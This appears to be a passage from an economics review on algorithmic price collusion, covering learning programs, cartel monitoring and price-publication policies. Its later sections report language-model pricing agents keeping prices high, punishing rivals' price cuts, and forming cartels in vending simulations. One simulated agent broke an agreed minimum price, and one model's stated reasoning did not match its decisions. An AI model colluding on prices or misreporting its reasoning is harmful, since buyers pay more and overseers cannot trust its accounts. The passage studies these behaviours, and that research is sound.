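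Suppose the sellers in the example market can charge only 5.33 or 7.5, and demand always has its average strength of 7. The program tries each price once before it compares them. If seller 1 starts with 5.33 and seller 2 with 7.5, they swap in the second period, and each has then earned 23.47 at the low price and 14.08 at the high one. Their records are identical, so from the third period on the same program makes the same choice for both, and neither sees again what it would earn by undercutting the other. Each now earns 18.78 in a period when both charge the low price and 21.13 when both charge the high one. The bonus keeps returning both sellers to the price they have tried less, until their average earnings at each price approach those two figures and the program favors 7.5.

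In Hansen and colleagues' market, a seller whose rival always charges the same price sees sales of 0.48 − 0.3 × price, for which the best price is 0.8. If the rival's price averages 0.4 and is unrelated to the seller's own, sales look like 0.72 − 0.9 × price, and the best price is 0.4. Sellers whose prices move together therefore underestimate how strongly customers react to price. The paper's abstract describes them as overestimating it, but a seller that did so would charge less. Noise breaks the link between the two sellers' prices by giving them different results, so they stop trying the same prices at the same time.

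More noise lowers prices even in a market where nobody monitors anybody. So if prices fall after an experimenter adds noise, that alone does not prove that fear of punishment had kept them high.

*Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) examined a broad class of such programs, and its journal version concludes that most practical ones reach competitive prices. Prices stayed high only in specific, symmetric setups, and this effect disappeared as the number of sellers grew.

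### Estimates that rise and fall together

Two programs can become linked even if they experiment independently and at random. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, studied Q-learning programs with no memory, which have one table entry per action and so cannot react to anything a rival did. Each of two players has $2 and either keeps it or puts it into a shared pool, which grows by a factor g and is then split equally. If g is 1.8, the players get $3.60 each when both invest and $2 each when neither does. If only one invests, it gets $1.80 and the other $3.80. Keeping the money always pays 20 cents more, whatever the other player does, but the programs invest most of the time, in a cycle:

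1. While both invest, each occasionally experiments with keeping its money and gets $3.80. The entry for keeping slowly rises until it overtakes the entry for investing in one of the tables.
2. That program starts keeping its money. The other now gets only $1.80 from investing and soon stops too.
3. Both get $2 a round. They keep their money in nearly every round, so the entry for keeping falls fast.
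4. They rarely try investing, so its entry stays close to what it was when both invested. Investing soon looks better again, and both return to it at almost the same time.

Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. They proved that when programs start with the same estimates, mutual investment is certain to die out only if the programs act at random at least 1 − √((2 − g)/g) of the time. For g = 1.8 that is two-thirds of the time, but researchers usually have programs act at random 10 per cent of the time or less. At 10 per cent, their formula implies that programs caught in the cycle prefer to invest about 99 per cent of the time.

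In a pricing game, the brief phases of joint defection would look like the price wars in Green and Porter's model. But the cycle arises because each program updates the entry for its usual action often and the other entry rarely, not because it responds to anything it observed about its rival.

### Prices a program never tries

John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes studied programs that never experiment and always charge the price with the highest entry. Banchio and Mantegazza analyse a two-price version of their market. Sellers have no costs, and buyers purchase 3 − (lower price) units from the cheaper seller, or half that amount from each if the prices are equal.

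| Own profit | Rival charges 0.5 | Rival charges 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Charge 0.5 | 0.625 | 1.25 |
| Charge 2 | 0 | 1 |

A price of 0.5 always earns more than a price of 2. But suppose both programs last charged 0.5 at the same time, so they estimate that it earns 0.625, and suppose they estimate that a price of 2 earns 1. They both charge 2, earn 1 as expected, and never learn that undercutting the other would earn 1.25. The Q-learners that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso audited also missed profitable deviations, although they had experimented heavily at first.

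Asker and colleagues found a fix that works like Tran and Yu's fix for over-pruning. In every period, the program updates the entry for each price with what that price would have earned against the rival's actual price. After one period at 2, the program calculates that 0.5 would have earned 1.25. The entry for 0.5 soon rises above 1, and both sellers switch to it. A price of 2 would then earn nothing, so its entry falls towards zero and the sellers do not go back. In the full version of the market, with a unit cost of 2 and 100 prices up to 10, Banchio and Mantegazza proved that programs that experiment slightly and learn about all prices at the same speed end at one of the two Nash prices, 2.03 or 2.13.

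This remedy requires a program to have data on the rival's price and on how buyers would have responded to other prices, unless the marketplace reports what those other prices would have earned. Information about the rival's price therefore helps to lower prices in this case, whereas a seller with a trigger strategy uses it to keep prices high.

### Demand estimates that leave out the rival

Many firms set prices without reinforcement learning. They fit a demand curve to their own past prices and sales, charge the price that maximises estimated profit, add the new data and repeat. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (Baek, Farias and Wu, 2026) analyses sellers who do this but leave the rival's price out of the estimate. The sellers initially set prices randomly and independently, then never experiment again.

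In the example market, suppose both sellers begin with small experiments around a price of 4:

1. Their experiments are independent, so each correctly finds that it loses one unit of sales per unit of price. With the rival at about 4, its estimated sales are 9 − price, and the best price is 5.
2. Both raise their prices to 5. Each now sells 4.5 units, compared with 5 before. Because the rival's price rose too, sales fell by only half a unit.
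3. This joint increase dwarfs the early experiments, so each seller now estimates its sales as 7 − 0.5 × price. The best price on that line is 7.5, the joint-profit price.
4. At 7.5 each sells 3.25 units, exactly as the estimate predicts, so neither has any reason to revise it.

Baek and colleagues proved that this is the general outcome when the sellers start at the same average price below the Nash price, in the limit of small early experiments and a long history. If that shared average is between the Nash and joint-profit prices, they end where they started. When two sellers start at different averages, both still end above the Nash price if each starts above its best reply to the other's average, or if each starts below it. At least a quarter of all possible starting pairs meet this condition.

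Over shorter histories, chance affects where prices settle. In 2,500 simulated runs with a Nash price of 0.667 and a joint-profit-maximizing price of 1, sellers who started around 0.66 stayed near the Nash price in about a quarter of runs and ended close to 1 in the rest. Larger early price experiments moved prices back towards the Nash level, because each seller's price then varied more independently of its rival's.

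Baek and colleagues also simulated 801 rental homes in Boston. The median rent ended above the Nash level for most starting points, and most of the increase came within 50 periods. They used actual rents as the Nash benchmark, so the simulation can only estimate how far Boston's rents could rise if every landlord priced this way, not whether they are already inflated.

The result is different in *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing* (Light and Wang, 2026), where sellers never stop experimenting and re-estimate demand from the latest batch of data. Prices converge to the Nash price if the experiments are independent, even when sellers cannot see each other's prices, but rise above it if the experiments are correlated. In the example market, Light and Wang's condition gives a price of 5.33 if the correlation is zero, 6.2 if it is 0.5 and 7.5 if it is 1. Experiments can be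 correlated without any agreement, since repricing tools may reset many sellers' prices at night and sales events such as Black Friday move many prices at once.

Yang, Gao and Wang (2026) also studied sellers who keep experimenting. According to Baek and colleagues, Yang and colleagues too found that independent experiments lead to the Nash price, and that higher prices require sellers to be linked in some other way, in their case by imitating each other's prices. Baek and colleagues' sellers need no such link because they stop experimenting. Their joint price movements then dominate the data, and no new independent variation corrects the estimate.

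In Light and Wang's model, prices go to the Nash level if sellers see all rival prices and include them in the estimate, even when their experiments are correlated. When small sellers track one large seller but not each other, positively correlated experiments can instead push prices below the Nash level.

### Would a seller choose to ignore its rivals?

Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, argue that sellers could not keep prices high for long by deliberately ignoring their rivals' prices. They compare "oblivious" sellers, who leave rivals' prices out of their demand estimates, with "informed" sellers, who include them. When two oblivious sellers reduce their price experiments at the rate that suits a monopolist, the final price varies between runs, from near the Nash price to near the price that maximizes joint profit. But a seller whose price varies much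 more than its rivals' gets better estimates and loses less revenue, so each has a reason to experiment more than the others. Once they all experiment constantly, prices converge to the Nash level and the experiments keep costing them money.

An informed seller learns the true demand curve and avoids that permanent cost. In Wu and Zeevi's analysis, it earns more than an oblivious rival, and being informed is the better choice whatever the rival does. The market is stable only when every seller is informed, and prices are then competitive. This is a good reason to doubt that deliberate ignorance would keep prices high for long, although the result depends on sellers being able to observe rivals' prices and being free to change their method.

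However, modelling the rival does not always restore competition. In *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024), two firms care only about current profit, and each chooses among simple models of how the other's price reacts to its own. They still reach collusive outcomes.

### A fixed price distribution against a learner

Sellers can also reach high prices without making mistakes of this kind. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues) studies a market where the cheaper seller gets all the customers, nobody pays more than 1 and production is free, so the Nash price is close to zero. One seller, the learner, uses a no-regret program, which in the long run earns almost as much per round as the best single price would have earned against the same rival prices. The other, the optimizer, draws each price at random from a fixed distribution and never reacts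 to anything.

Suppose the optimizer picks any price between 0 and 1 with equal chance. A learner that charges p makes the sale with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average, so it settles at 0.5 and earns 0.25. The optimizer sells whenever it draws a price below 0.5, and earns 0.125 on average. Buyers pay 0.375 on average, far above the competitive price.

The optimizer can do better by charging high prices more often. It can charge 1 with probability 1/e, or about 37 per cent, and otherwise draw prices between 0.37 and 1 so that its overall chance of exceeding any price p in that range is 0.37/p. The learner then earns about 0.37 at every price in the range. If the optimizer puts slightly more weight on the highest prices, the learner earns most by staying just below 1. The optimizer also earns about 0.37, from the rounds in which it draws a lower price. Buyers pay 2/e on average,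 or about 0.74. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found this average numerically for grids of up to 200 prices.

They also proved a more general result with much weaker constants. If the optimizer does at least as well as it would by pricing uniformly at random, both sellers earn a fixed share of the monopoly revenue, however fine the price grid. The learner gets its share because an optimizer that earns c per round must charge at least c/2 in at least a fraction c/2 of the rounds. The learner would therefore have earned at least c²/8 per round by always charging c/2, and its no-regret guarantee ensures it earns almost that much.

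With a slightly stronger guarantee for the learner, the pair is also an approximate equilibrium among all possible pricing programs. The learner already plays its best reply to a fixed distribution. If the optimizer undercut the learner in every round, the learner would lower its own price, so in the long run no other program earns the optimizer noticeably more than the best fixed distribution.

### Two learners with no swap regret

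The stronger guarantee is called no swap regret. Swap regret compares a program's actual profit with what it would have earned if it had charged a different price in all the rounds where it charged a particular one, with the rival's prices unchanged. A program has no swap regret if the most it could have added to its average profit through any set of such replacements shrinks to zero in the long run. Two sellers who charge 7.5 in every round of the example market fail this test, because each would have earned 2.64 more per round by charging 5.875 instead.

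In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024), Jason Hartline and two colleagues applied this idea to pricing. If both sellers have no swap regret, their average price must converge to the competitive one. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* traces the result to a theorem from 2000, which shows that the joint pattern of play of such programs approaches a correlated equilibrium of the single round. In the example market, this means both sellers charge 5.33.

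Ordinary no-regret programs do not guarantee competitive prices, since some pairs of them can settle on high prices even in the market where the cheaper seller makes every sale. But Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved that two mean-based no-regret programs, such as multiplicative weights, end at the competitive price in that market.

The test holds the rival's prices fixed, so it ignores any price war that a cut would have provoked. A seller that keeps its price high for fear of retaliation therefore fails, and so does one that has never tried a lower price. The optimizer with the fixed distribution fails by a wide margin, since against a learner at 0.98 it earned 0.37 per round when it could have earned 0.97 by always charging 0.97. For these reasons, some researchers want regulators to audit pricing programs for regret.

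### Is it collusion?

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues suggested that the definition of collusion might need to include strategies without threats. Hartline (2026), in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, replied that their example is non-competitive but not collusive. Collusion requires choices by at least two parties, each with a reasonable non-collusive option. The learner has no such option, because it faces only a fixed demand curve, and any good pricing program would learn the best reply to it. Only the optimizer behaves non-competitively, by aiming at the equilibrium of the repeated game instead of the equilibrium of a single round.

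Hartline is persuasive about who is responsible, but the equilibrium result stands because an optimizer that switched to competitive behavior would give up most of its profit. Hartline also concedes that a regulator may struggle to tell a manipulator from a seller that prices naively. Aaron Roth, one of Arunachaleswaran's co-authors, described the difficulty to Quanta Magazine: "One way to have regret is just to be kind of dumb." Hartline concludes that regulation must cover both kinds of seller.

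Other researchers define collusion differently. Calvano and colleagues require a scheme of reward and punishment, which excludes every case in this section. The review *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* counts any outcome above the Nash equilibrium that learning algorithms produce without being programmed to. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* also applies the word to outcomes, and quotes Asker and colleagues' argument that high prices harm consumers whatever produced them. Banchio and Mantegazza classify spontaneous coupling as collusion because its outcomes look just like those of firms that punish each other under imperfect monitoring.

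*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* quotes the US Supreme Court's definition of tacit collusion, in which firms share monopoly power by recognising their common interests and interdependence. The Court adds that this is not in itself unlawful. Sellers whose programs treat rivals as noise hardly fit the definition.

An outcome-based definition of collusion makes sense for measuring harm to buyers. The definition based on reward and punishment is more useful for judging whether undetectable price cuts protect competition, because only punishment requires a seller to notice a cut.

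### What a hardness result could touch

A proof that price cuts are computationally hard to detect would not rule out high prices caused by correlated experiments, coupled estimates, untried prices or misspecified demand curves, because none of these depends on detecting cuts. Sellers in these cases could safely cut their prices but don't, because their data don't show that it would be profitable.

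The fixed distribution comes closer to Maymin's setting because the learner's response keeps the optimizer from undercutting more often. But multiplicative weights can produce that response with little computation. Hardness would matter only if the learner could neither see the rival's prices nor work out from its own sales what each price would have earned.

Hiding rivals' prices to prevent retaliation could keep prices high where high prices depend on mistakes, because it would make it harder for sellers to use counterfactual updating or to include rivals in their demand estimates. More capable programs might stop making these mistakes, but they could also find the optimizer's fixed distribution, which is profitable even if the learner makes no mistakes.

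## Do language-model agents watch and punish one another?

A Q-learning program starts with no information about its rival. A large language model has been trained on text that describes price wars, and a seller can use it to set prices without further training. Such a model might keep prices high from the start because it predicts that a rival would retaliate against a price cut. That would not show that the model itself retaliates when a rival cuts prices, or that it does so strongly enough to deter a cut.

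### Two sellers run by GPT-4

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, gave each of two sellers its own language model. They used the logit market from the Q-learning experiments, where the Nash price is 1.47 and the price that maximizes joint profit is 1.93. They chose GPT-4 because it was the only one of five models that reliably found the profit-maximizing price as a monopolist.

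Each period, an agent receives its unit cost, a price ceiling, and a record of its own sales and profits and both sellers' prices over the last 100 periods. It does not see the demand curve, and nobody tells it that its rival is a program. It writes plans and insights for its next turn, then sets a price. The agents cannot exchange messages, but monitoring is perfect because both see every price.

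Fish and colleagues compared two prompts that both ask for the highest long-run profit. The first adds that the agent should not undermine profitability. The second suggests risky or aggressive experiments and mentions that undercutting the competitor usually leads to more sales. They ran 21 markets with each prompt for 300 periods. With the second prompt, the price averaged 1.69 over the last 50 periods, nearly halfway from the Nash price to the price that maximizes joint profit. With the first, the price was much higher, sometimes above 1.93, and profits came close to the maximum. The second prompt did not lower prices by teaching the agents something new, since agents with each prompt said that undercutting sells more all 20 times they were asked.

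When one seller used the first prompt and the other used the second, the seller with the second prompt charged less and earned more. The seller with the first prompt charged less than sellers did in markets where both used that prompt, but not by enough to remove its rival's advantage.

Prices also stayed high when demand varied slightly at random, but this variation did not make price cuts harder to detect, because the agents still saw each other's prices. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the first-prompt experiment with GPT-5.2. The average price was 70 per cent of the way to the joint-profit price, at 1.79, but average profit was only 43 per cent of the way to the joint maximum, probably because some sellers priced above the joint-profit price.

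### Fear of a price war

Fish and colleagues searched the agents' plans to find out why prices stayed high. Of 88,419 sentences, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. About 60 per cent of the 221 came from agents with the first prompt, which also produced the higher prices.

The researchers then tested whether sentences about price wars or undercutting in an agent's plans affect its prices. They reset finished markets to an early period, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and erased its insights. The agent's next price was 0.039 higher on average, about 9 per cent of the gap between the Nash and joint-profit prices. Sentences about undercutting lowered the next price by 0.038. Erasing the insights cannot explain both results, because the researchers erased them in both tests and the prices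 moved in opposite directions.

This is good evidence that writing about avoiding a price war makes a model charge more, but it does not show whether the rival would have started one. Instructions about patience had a less predictable effect. When Fish and colleagues changed the second prompt to say that earlier profit is always preferable, the average price stayed at 1.69 and the agents' plans mentioned price wars 1.7 times as often, so a sentence in a prompt evidently does not work like a lower discount factor.

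### Following a rival's price

Fish and colleagues also estimated how an agent's price depends on both sellers' prices in the previous period. A rival's price cut of 1 was associated with the agent cutting its own price by 0.10 in the next period under the first prompt, and by 0.02 under the second. Agents' prices tended to stay close to their previous levels, so the response faded over several periods. Fish and colleagues interpret this pattern as consistent with reward and punishment.

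The estimated response is too weak to deter cheating. Suppose both sellers charge 1.80 and earn 32.7 each. One cuts its price to 1.62 for one period and earns 36.4, a gain of 3.7. Under the estimates for the first prompt, the rival then charges 1.78 and gradually returns to 1.80, which costs the cheating seller only about 1.9 in total. A rival might respond more strongly to a large, sudden cut than to the small movements in the data, but the regression cannot show whether it would.

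A positive response is not necessarily punishment either. In the example market, a seller with no interest in the future lowers its price by 0.25 for every 1 that its rival cuts. Tran and Yu calculated that in the logit market such a seller would cut by 0.29 to 0.44 for every 1. They also ran the regression on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model, after telling it to consider only current profit. The coefficient was 0.21, twice GPT-4's.

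Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the original experiment with the cheaper model DeepSeek-V3.1 and found lower prices. With the first prompt, 76 per cent of runs ended above the Nash price, but with the second, the average price was below it. The regression coefficients were 0.08 for the first prompt and 0.17 for the second, so the agents that followed their rivals more closely charged less. If punishment supported the high prices, one would expect those agents to charge more.

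### Forcing a price cut

Tran and Yu tested punishment directly by forcing price cuts in copied markets, as they had done with Q-learning traders. They cut the price either by 10 per cent or to the best reply to the rival's price. The table shows how much the rival cut its own price one period later, per unit of the forced cut.

| Agent | Rival's response | Did the forced cut pay? |
|---|---|---|
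| Qwen3-8B, no instruction to punish | 0.09 | Yes |
| gpt-oss-20b, with a prompt from Fish and colleagues | 0.23 | Unclear |
| GPT-5.2, with a prompt from Fish and colleagues | 1.01 | Unclear |
| Qwen3-8B, told to punish | 1.72 | No |

Of nine untrained pricing agents, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts without being told to. It matched a rival's cut in full, whereas a seller that maximises current profit would be expected to match only 0.37 of it. A version of GPT-5.2 told to care only about the present did not match the cut in full. In the example with prices of 1.80 and 1.62, full matching for one period would cost the cheating seller 9.8, enough to deter the cut, but the measured profits were too noisy to confirm this.

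Punishment also did not reliably produce high prices. Only two of GPT-5.2's eight markets reached cartel-like prices, and average profit was not significantly above the Nash level. These markets were shorter than the original ones, and prices in two of them were still falling after 100 periods.

Other models charged high prices without punishing one another. Quoting prices in a currency unit a tenth as large changed six of the seven collusion indices that Tran and Yu measured under their own prompt. A trigger strategy would not depend on the unit, so the models probably relied on numbers that looked reasonable.

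*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) reports a similar effect in a pilot with GPT-6-Luna. Prices settled near the joint-profit level in three of five markets and stayed above it in the other two. When Cahyono replaced one seller in each of the three markets with a new agent, the new agent opened near the price ceiling in its prompt, which could not have been a response to anything its rival had done. Both sellers' prices were then in the collusive range in only nine of 30 periods, because prices rose above it.

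### What training adds

Tran and Yu also used reinforcement learning to train small language models in this market. Qwen3-0.6B models that trained against copies of themselves learned a fixed mark-up near the Nash price and did not respond to their rivals' prices. Against a program that always copied the model's last price, and so punished any cut, they learned to charge 2.00, twice the unit cost. Two of these models playing each other earned about 1.5 times the Nash profit, but neither reacted when the other cut its price, and the cut was profitable.

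In another experiment, the training rival cut its price in about half of all periods. Only a costly price war stopped the cuts, and only for ten periods. The models learned to match the rival's cuts. When paired with each other, they usually charged the same price, 2.00, and earned the same high profits as the models that never punished. In four of nine training runs, a model that cut its price by 10 per cent lost money by doing so. In the main pair, cuts of up to 5 per cent were still profitable even though the rival matched them.

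None of these models learned to fight the price war, although it would have been more profitable than matching. They tried it only 5 to 23 times in roughly 40,000 responses to a price cut, too seldom to learn its value. When Tran and Yu forced a price war in one response out of ten during training, all four models learned it, but three of them used it only in situations like those where they had practised it, so general knowledge of price wars was evidently not enough.

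### What agents write and what they do

GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46 per cent of its responses, and it retaliated. Open-weight models mentioned them in up to 16 per cent of responses, but Tran and Yu found no retaliation by these models. A written plan is therefore weak evidence that an agent will retaliate, even though implanted text can change the agent's own price.

Accurate explanations do not guarantee competitive prices. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) compared nine models in markets with two and three sellers. The most collusive model reported its cooperative intent accurately, but its stated reasoning did not match the structure of its decisions. The model whose reasoning best matched its decisions also kept prices above the Nash level in both markets.

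Garra's counts don't clearly show that a warning about regulators or simulated damages reduced talk of price wars. The reported number of sentences about price wars fell from 1,610 to 503 after the warning and to 670 under simulated damages, but the first total appears to cover 42 runs and the others 14 each. If so, the counts per run are about 38, 36 and 48.

### Hiding the rival's price

*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of using a language model to set prices. In one, the model receives the full record, including its rival's prices, and sets a price every period. In the other, it receives a summary of its own results and chooses the probability of charging each price every 25 or 50 periods. The first kind of agent kept prices high even when the cheaper seller won every customer, while the second moved close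 to the competitive price.

Further tests in the logit market examined the differences separately. Asking for probabilities instead of a single price had little effect, while hiding the rival's price or summarising the record lowered prices most. Each variation had only five runs, and the results varied widely.

This is consistent with agents needing to see price cuts to punish them. But Bichler and colleagues did not force a price cut in these tests, and hiding the rival's price also removes a number that an agent can copy. Copying may matter a great deal, since most of the trained models that Tran and Yu tested opened at whatever "reference price" the prompt contained, even when it was a price-war level.

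Some agents that saw every price also tolerated undercutting for a long time. Bichler and colleagues matched one such agent against a learning program called coin betting, which kept its price just below the agent's and earned 71 per cent of the combined profit over 300 periods. The agent gave up its high price only after about 200 periods, which would be too slow to deter many cheats. In other markets, one language model held a high price while another repeatedly undercut it, and both prices stayed above cost.

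### Warnings, damages and a third seller

Garra tested three ways of lowering DeepSeek's prices, with seven runs for each prompt:

- A sentence in the prompt warned that a regulator was watching the market.
- A simulated regulator subtracted expected damages from profits. These grew with the size and duration of overcharging, and the agents saw only the reduced profit.
- A third seller charged random prices between 1.43 and 1.52 and never reacted to the others.

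| Intervention | Average price, first prompt | Average price, second prompt | Collusion index, first prompt | Collusion index, second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 1.40 | 0.57 | −0.17 |
| Warning | 1.58 | 1.45 | 0.24 | −0.04 |
| Expected damages | 1.51 | 1.43 | 0.08 | −0.09 |
| Random third seller | 1.33 | 1.29 | −0.37 | −0.57 |

The damages lowered prices without making rivals harder to watch. With the first prompt, the agents' estimated response to each other rose from 0.17 to 0.43 while prices fell almost to the Nash level. Garra therefore warns against treating every such response as collusive punishment.

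The third seller lowers the Nash price to 1.39, because customers have another option. With the first prompt, the two agents charged less than that, so each could have earned more by raising its own price. At least part of the fall in prices was therefore a mistake, though the newcomer may also have disrupted their coordination, since the two agents almost stopped following each other.

### Agents that can send messages

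Sellers that exchange messages can agree on a price openly, so their collusion is no longer tacit. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two such cases, each with three sellers of identical goods that nobody had told to cooperate. In one, a seller tried a higher price and the others followed, step by step. In the other, the sellers agreed on prices immediately.

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, has models run competing vending machines for a simulated year. According to *Andon Labs*, a summary of its work for Anthropic, the prompt threatens less profitable agents with shutdown. Several Claude models have fixed prices in these simulations:

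- Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel and the price of bottled water rose to $3.
- Claude Opus 4.8 considered whether its agreement counted as collusion, decided that the simulation allowed it, and raised its main drinks prices by about 34 per cent. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* adds that it often threatened a price war against sellers who left the agreed price.
- Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose fixing prices when it competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* also reports that it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations.

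Unlike Q-learning programs, a language model can state a punishment strategy in words, but the threats don't show that it would carry them out or that doing so would deter anyone. Agreements also broke down. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that in a later test with Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the most money, but too many other decisions affect a year's profit to tell whether breaking the agreement paid.

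## Does easier monitoring raise prices in real markets?

In most experiments with learning programs and language models, every seller could see its rivals' prices. Firms in real markets often have missing or false data. The records of prosecuted cartels show how firms coped with this. Several governments have also made secret prices public, and the results show what can happen when firms can see what their rivals charge.

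### How cartels checked on each other

Cartels that sold to industrial customers at privately negotiated prices usually monitored quantities. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2011), in *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels*, describe how five producers of lysine, an animal-feed additive, agreed in the early 1990s how many tons each would sell. Each firm phoned or mailed its sales figures to one of the five, Ajinomoto, where Kanji Mimoto compiled them into a monthly scorecard. A firm that exceeded its quota had to buy lysine from firms that had sold less than theirs. The citric acid cartel had a similar scheme. At a meeting in November 1991, its members determined that one firm had to buy 7,000 tons from another.

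A firm that secretly cut its price could also report false sales. Cheil, another lysine producer, later admitted that it had done so, and Ajinomoto itself hid 3,500 tons, about 5 per cent of its 1992 quota, from the cartel's auditors. In January 1995 the members were pleased to find that reported sales almost matched quotas, but the sales figures were partly false.

The lysine cartel still largely succeeded. Harrington and Skrzypacz point out that if firms know total demand, they can deter lying by punishing everyone whenever reported sales don't sum to that total. They proved that honest reporting can also be an equilibrium when total demand is uncertain but not too volatile. Spector (2015), in *Facilitating collusion by exchanging non-verifiable sales reports*, adds that cartels often got reliable sales figures about a year later. These figures reveal false reports unmistakably, whereas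 a loss of market share may be due to chance. Firms can therefore punish lying with a price war that honest members never set off.

Other cartels used evidence that their members could not easily falsify. Producers of sorbates, a group of food preservatives, compared the Japanese members' reported sales with Japan's export statistics and found that some sales were missing. Suppliers of industrial gas could see whose cylinders stood on a customer's premises. The auction houses Christie's and Sotheby's exchanged lists of clients who had signed before the houses made their agreement, so that an old, low commission would not look like cheating.

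Some firms colluded while sharing only their total sales. At a meeting in Italy, members of the isostatic graphite cartel passed around a calculator and each added its own sales, so that they saw only the total. Each could then work out its own market share, which, unlike its sales, does not fall just because demand is weak everywhere. Producers of copper plumbing tubes also switched to aggregate figures. Awaya and Krishna explain that such figures can be enough to sustain collusion, because total sales usually vary less than one firm's sales and tend to rise when a firm cuts its price.

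In a 2001 paper, David Genesove and Wallace Mullin studied notes from the weekly meetings of American sugar refiners. The refiners standardised their business practices to make discounts harder to hide, but did not fix prices directly. They also used the meetings to discuss whether a suspected price cut was really cheating.

In all these cases the firms lacked reliable data, so they collected more. The checks needed little more than addition and subtraction. However, most of these cartels sold a few standardised products, so their records are weak evidence about complex markets. If complexity prevents collusion, cartels should form mainly in simple markets, which is where most of these formed. The firms also talked to each other and could ask for monthly figures, which tacit colluders cannot do.

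### Pricing software at German petrol stations

Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change to a public database in real time, so rivals can see a cut almost immediately. Automatic pricing software became widely available there in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) found in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* that the software raised margins, the gap between retail and wholesale prices, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted it.

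No public record shows which stations adopted it, so the researchers inferred this from pricing behavior. Clark and Ershov (2023), who co-wrote the paper, describe the method in a summary with the same title. They tracked how often each station changed its price, how fast it reacted to rivals, and how strongly it responded to crude oil prices and to local weather. For each measure, they found the week in which the station's behavior changed most sharply. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changes came within four weeks of each other. About 20 per cent of stations met this test, mostly in the summer of 2017.

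Stations that adopted the software might have raised their margins anyway, perhaps because they had better managers. To allow for this, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. A brand's head office may subsidise the software, but its decision to do so should not depend on one station's circumstances. By this estimate, adoption raised margins by about 15 per cent overall. In markets with two or three stations, margins were almost 40 per cent higher where all of them adopted than where none did.

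Where both stations in a two-station market adopted, Assad's 2020 draft of the paper reported an increase of 28 per cent, and the 2021 draft by Assad, Clark and colleagues reported 38 per cent. Both drafts found no increase where only one station adopted.

According to the 2021 draft, margins did not start to rise until about a year after both stations had adopted the software, which the researchers took as a sign that the programs were learning to collude. If so, they learned in far fewer periods than the Q-learning programs that Calvano and colleagues studied, which needed at least 400,000. A station that changes its price 20 times a day has only about 7,300 periods in a year. Commercial software may need fewer periods because, as Clark and Ershov note, it first trains on historical data.

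Where all stations had adopted the software, they became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price increase. This is the study's best evidence that the software discouraged undercutting, since a seller that simply chose its best response to rivals' prices would follow both cuts and increases. But the study also used faster reactions to rivals as one sign that a station had adopted the software, so this result follows partly from the method.

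Faster reactions alone can hardly explain the higher margins. At an interest rate of 5 per cent a year, the daily discount factor is about 0.9999. The sellers in the example market could then deter a price cut even if it went unnoticed for more than ten years, and so could two sellers with identical products. Human managers who checked rivals' prices once a day could therefore already have sustained collusion. The software is more likely to have helped stations arrive at high prices than to have made cheating easier to detect.

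The stations may also have raised their prices without learning to collude. Harrington (2024) notes that software from one developer, a2i Systems, was widely adopted in Germany. If neighbouring stations use the same program, its design alone may raise their prices. Clark and Ershov could not observe which program each station used.

### When governments publish prices

In October 1993 Denmark's competition authority decided to publish what customers actually paid for two grades of ready-mixed concrete in three regions. Producers published list prices but gave large, confidential discounts. The authority hoped that builders would shop around and push prices down. Instead, average prices rose by 15 to 20 per cent within a year, while inflation was 1 to 2 per cent (Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard, *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*, 1997).

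The clearest change came around Aarhus. The first figures appeared in April 1994, and by July four local plants had raised their prices by 20 to 25 per cent. Their prices had differed from the average by up to 30 per cent, but this gap shrank to 2 to 4 per cent, and the largest discounts disappeared. The producers' trade association could not easily have supplied the same information, because a firm that gives secret discounts has a reason to lie about them.

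Albaek and colleagues found little sign that demand or costs had caused the increase, because producers had plenty of spare capacity and cement had become cheaper. However, the study had no earlier prices and no data from regions without publication for comparison. Producers might also have stopped giving large discounts because other customers could now see them and ask for the same, which would raise prices even if nobody feared retaliation. The authority ended publication in December 1996.

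In Chile, petrol stations had to start posting their prices on a government website in 2012. Regions joined at different times, and *Who Benefits from Information Disclosure?* (Luco, 2018) uses this to separate the website's effect from other changes. Margins rose by 9 per cent on average. They rose least, and in some places fell, where drivers often used a smartphone app to search for prices.

Montag, Sagimuldina and Winter (2023), in *Whom to Inform about Prices?*, compared German filling stations with French ones and found that Germany's 2013 fuel price database lowered prices on average. The large oil companies had already required their stations to report local rivals' prices several times a day, so the database gave new information mainly to drivers. Petrol prices fell more than diesel prices, probably because diesel drivers, who cover about twice the distance, already knew more about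 prices. Prices fell further where local radio stations began to announce the cheapest fuel.

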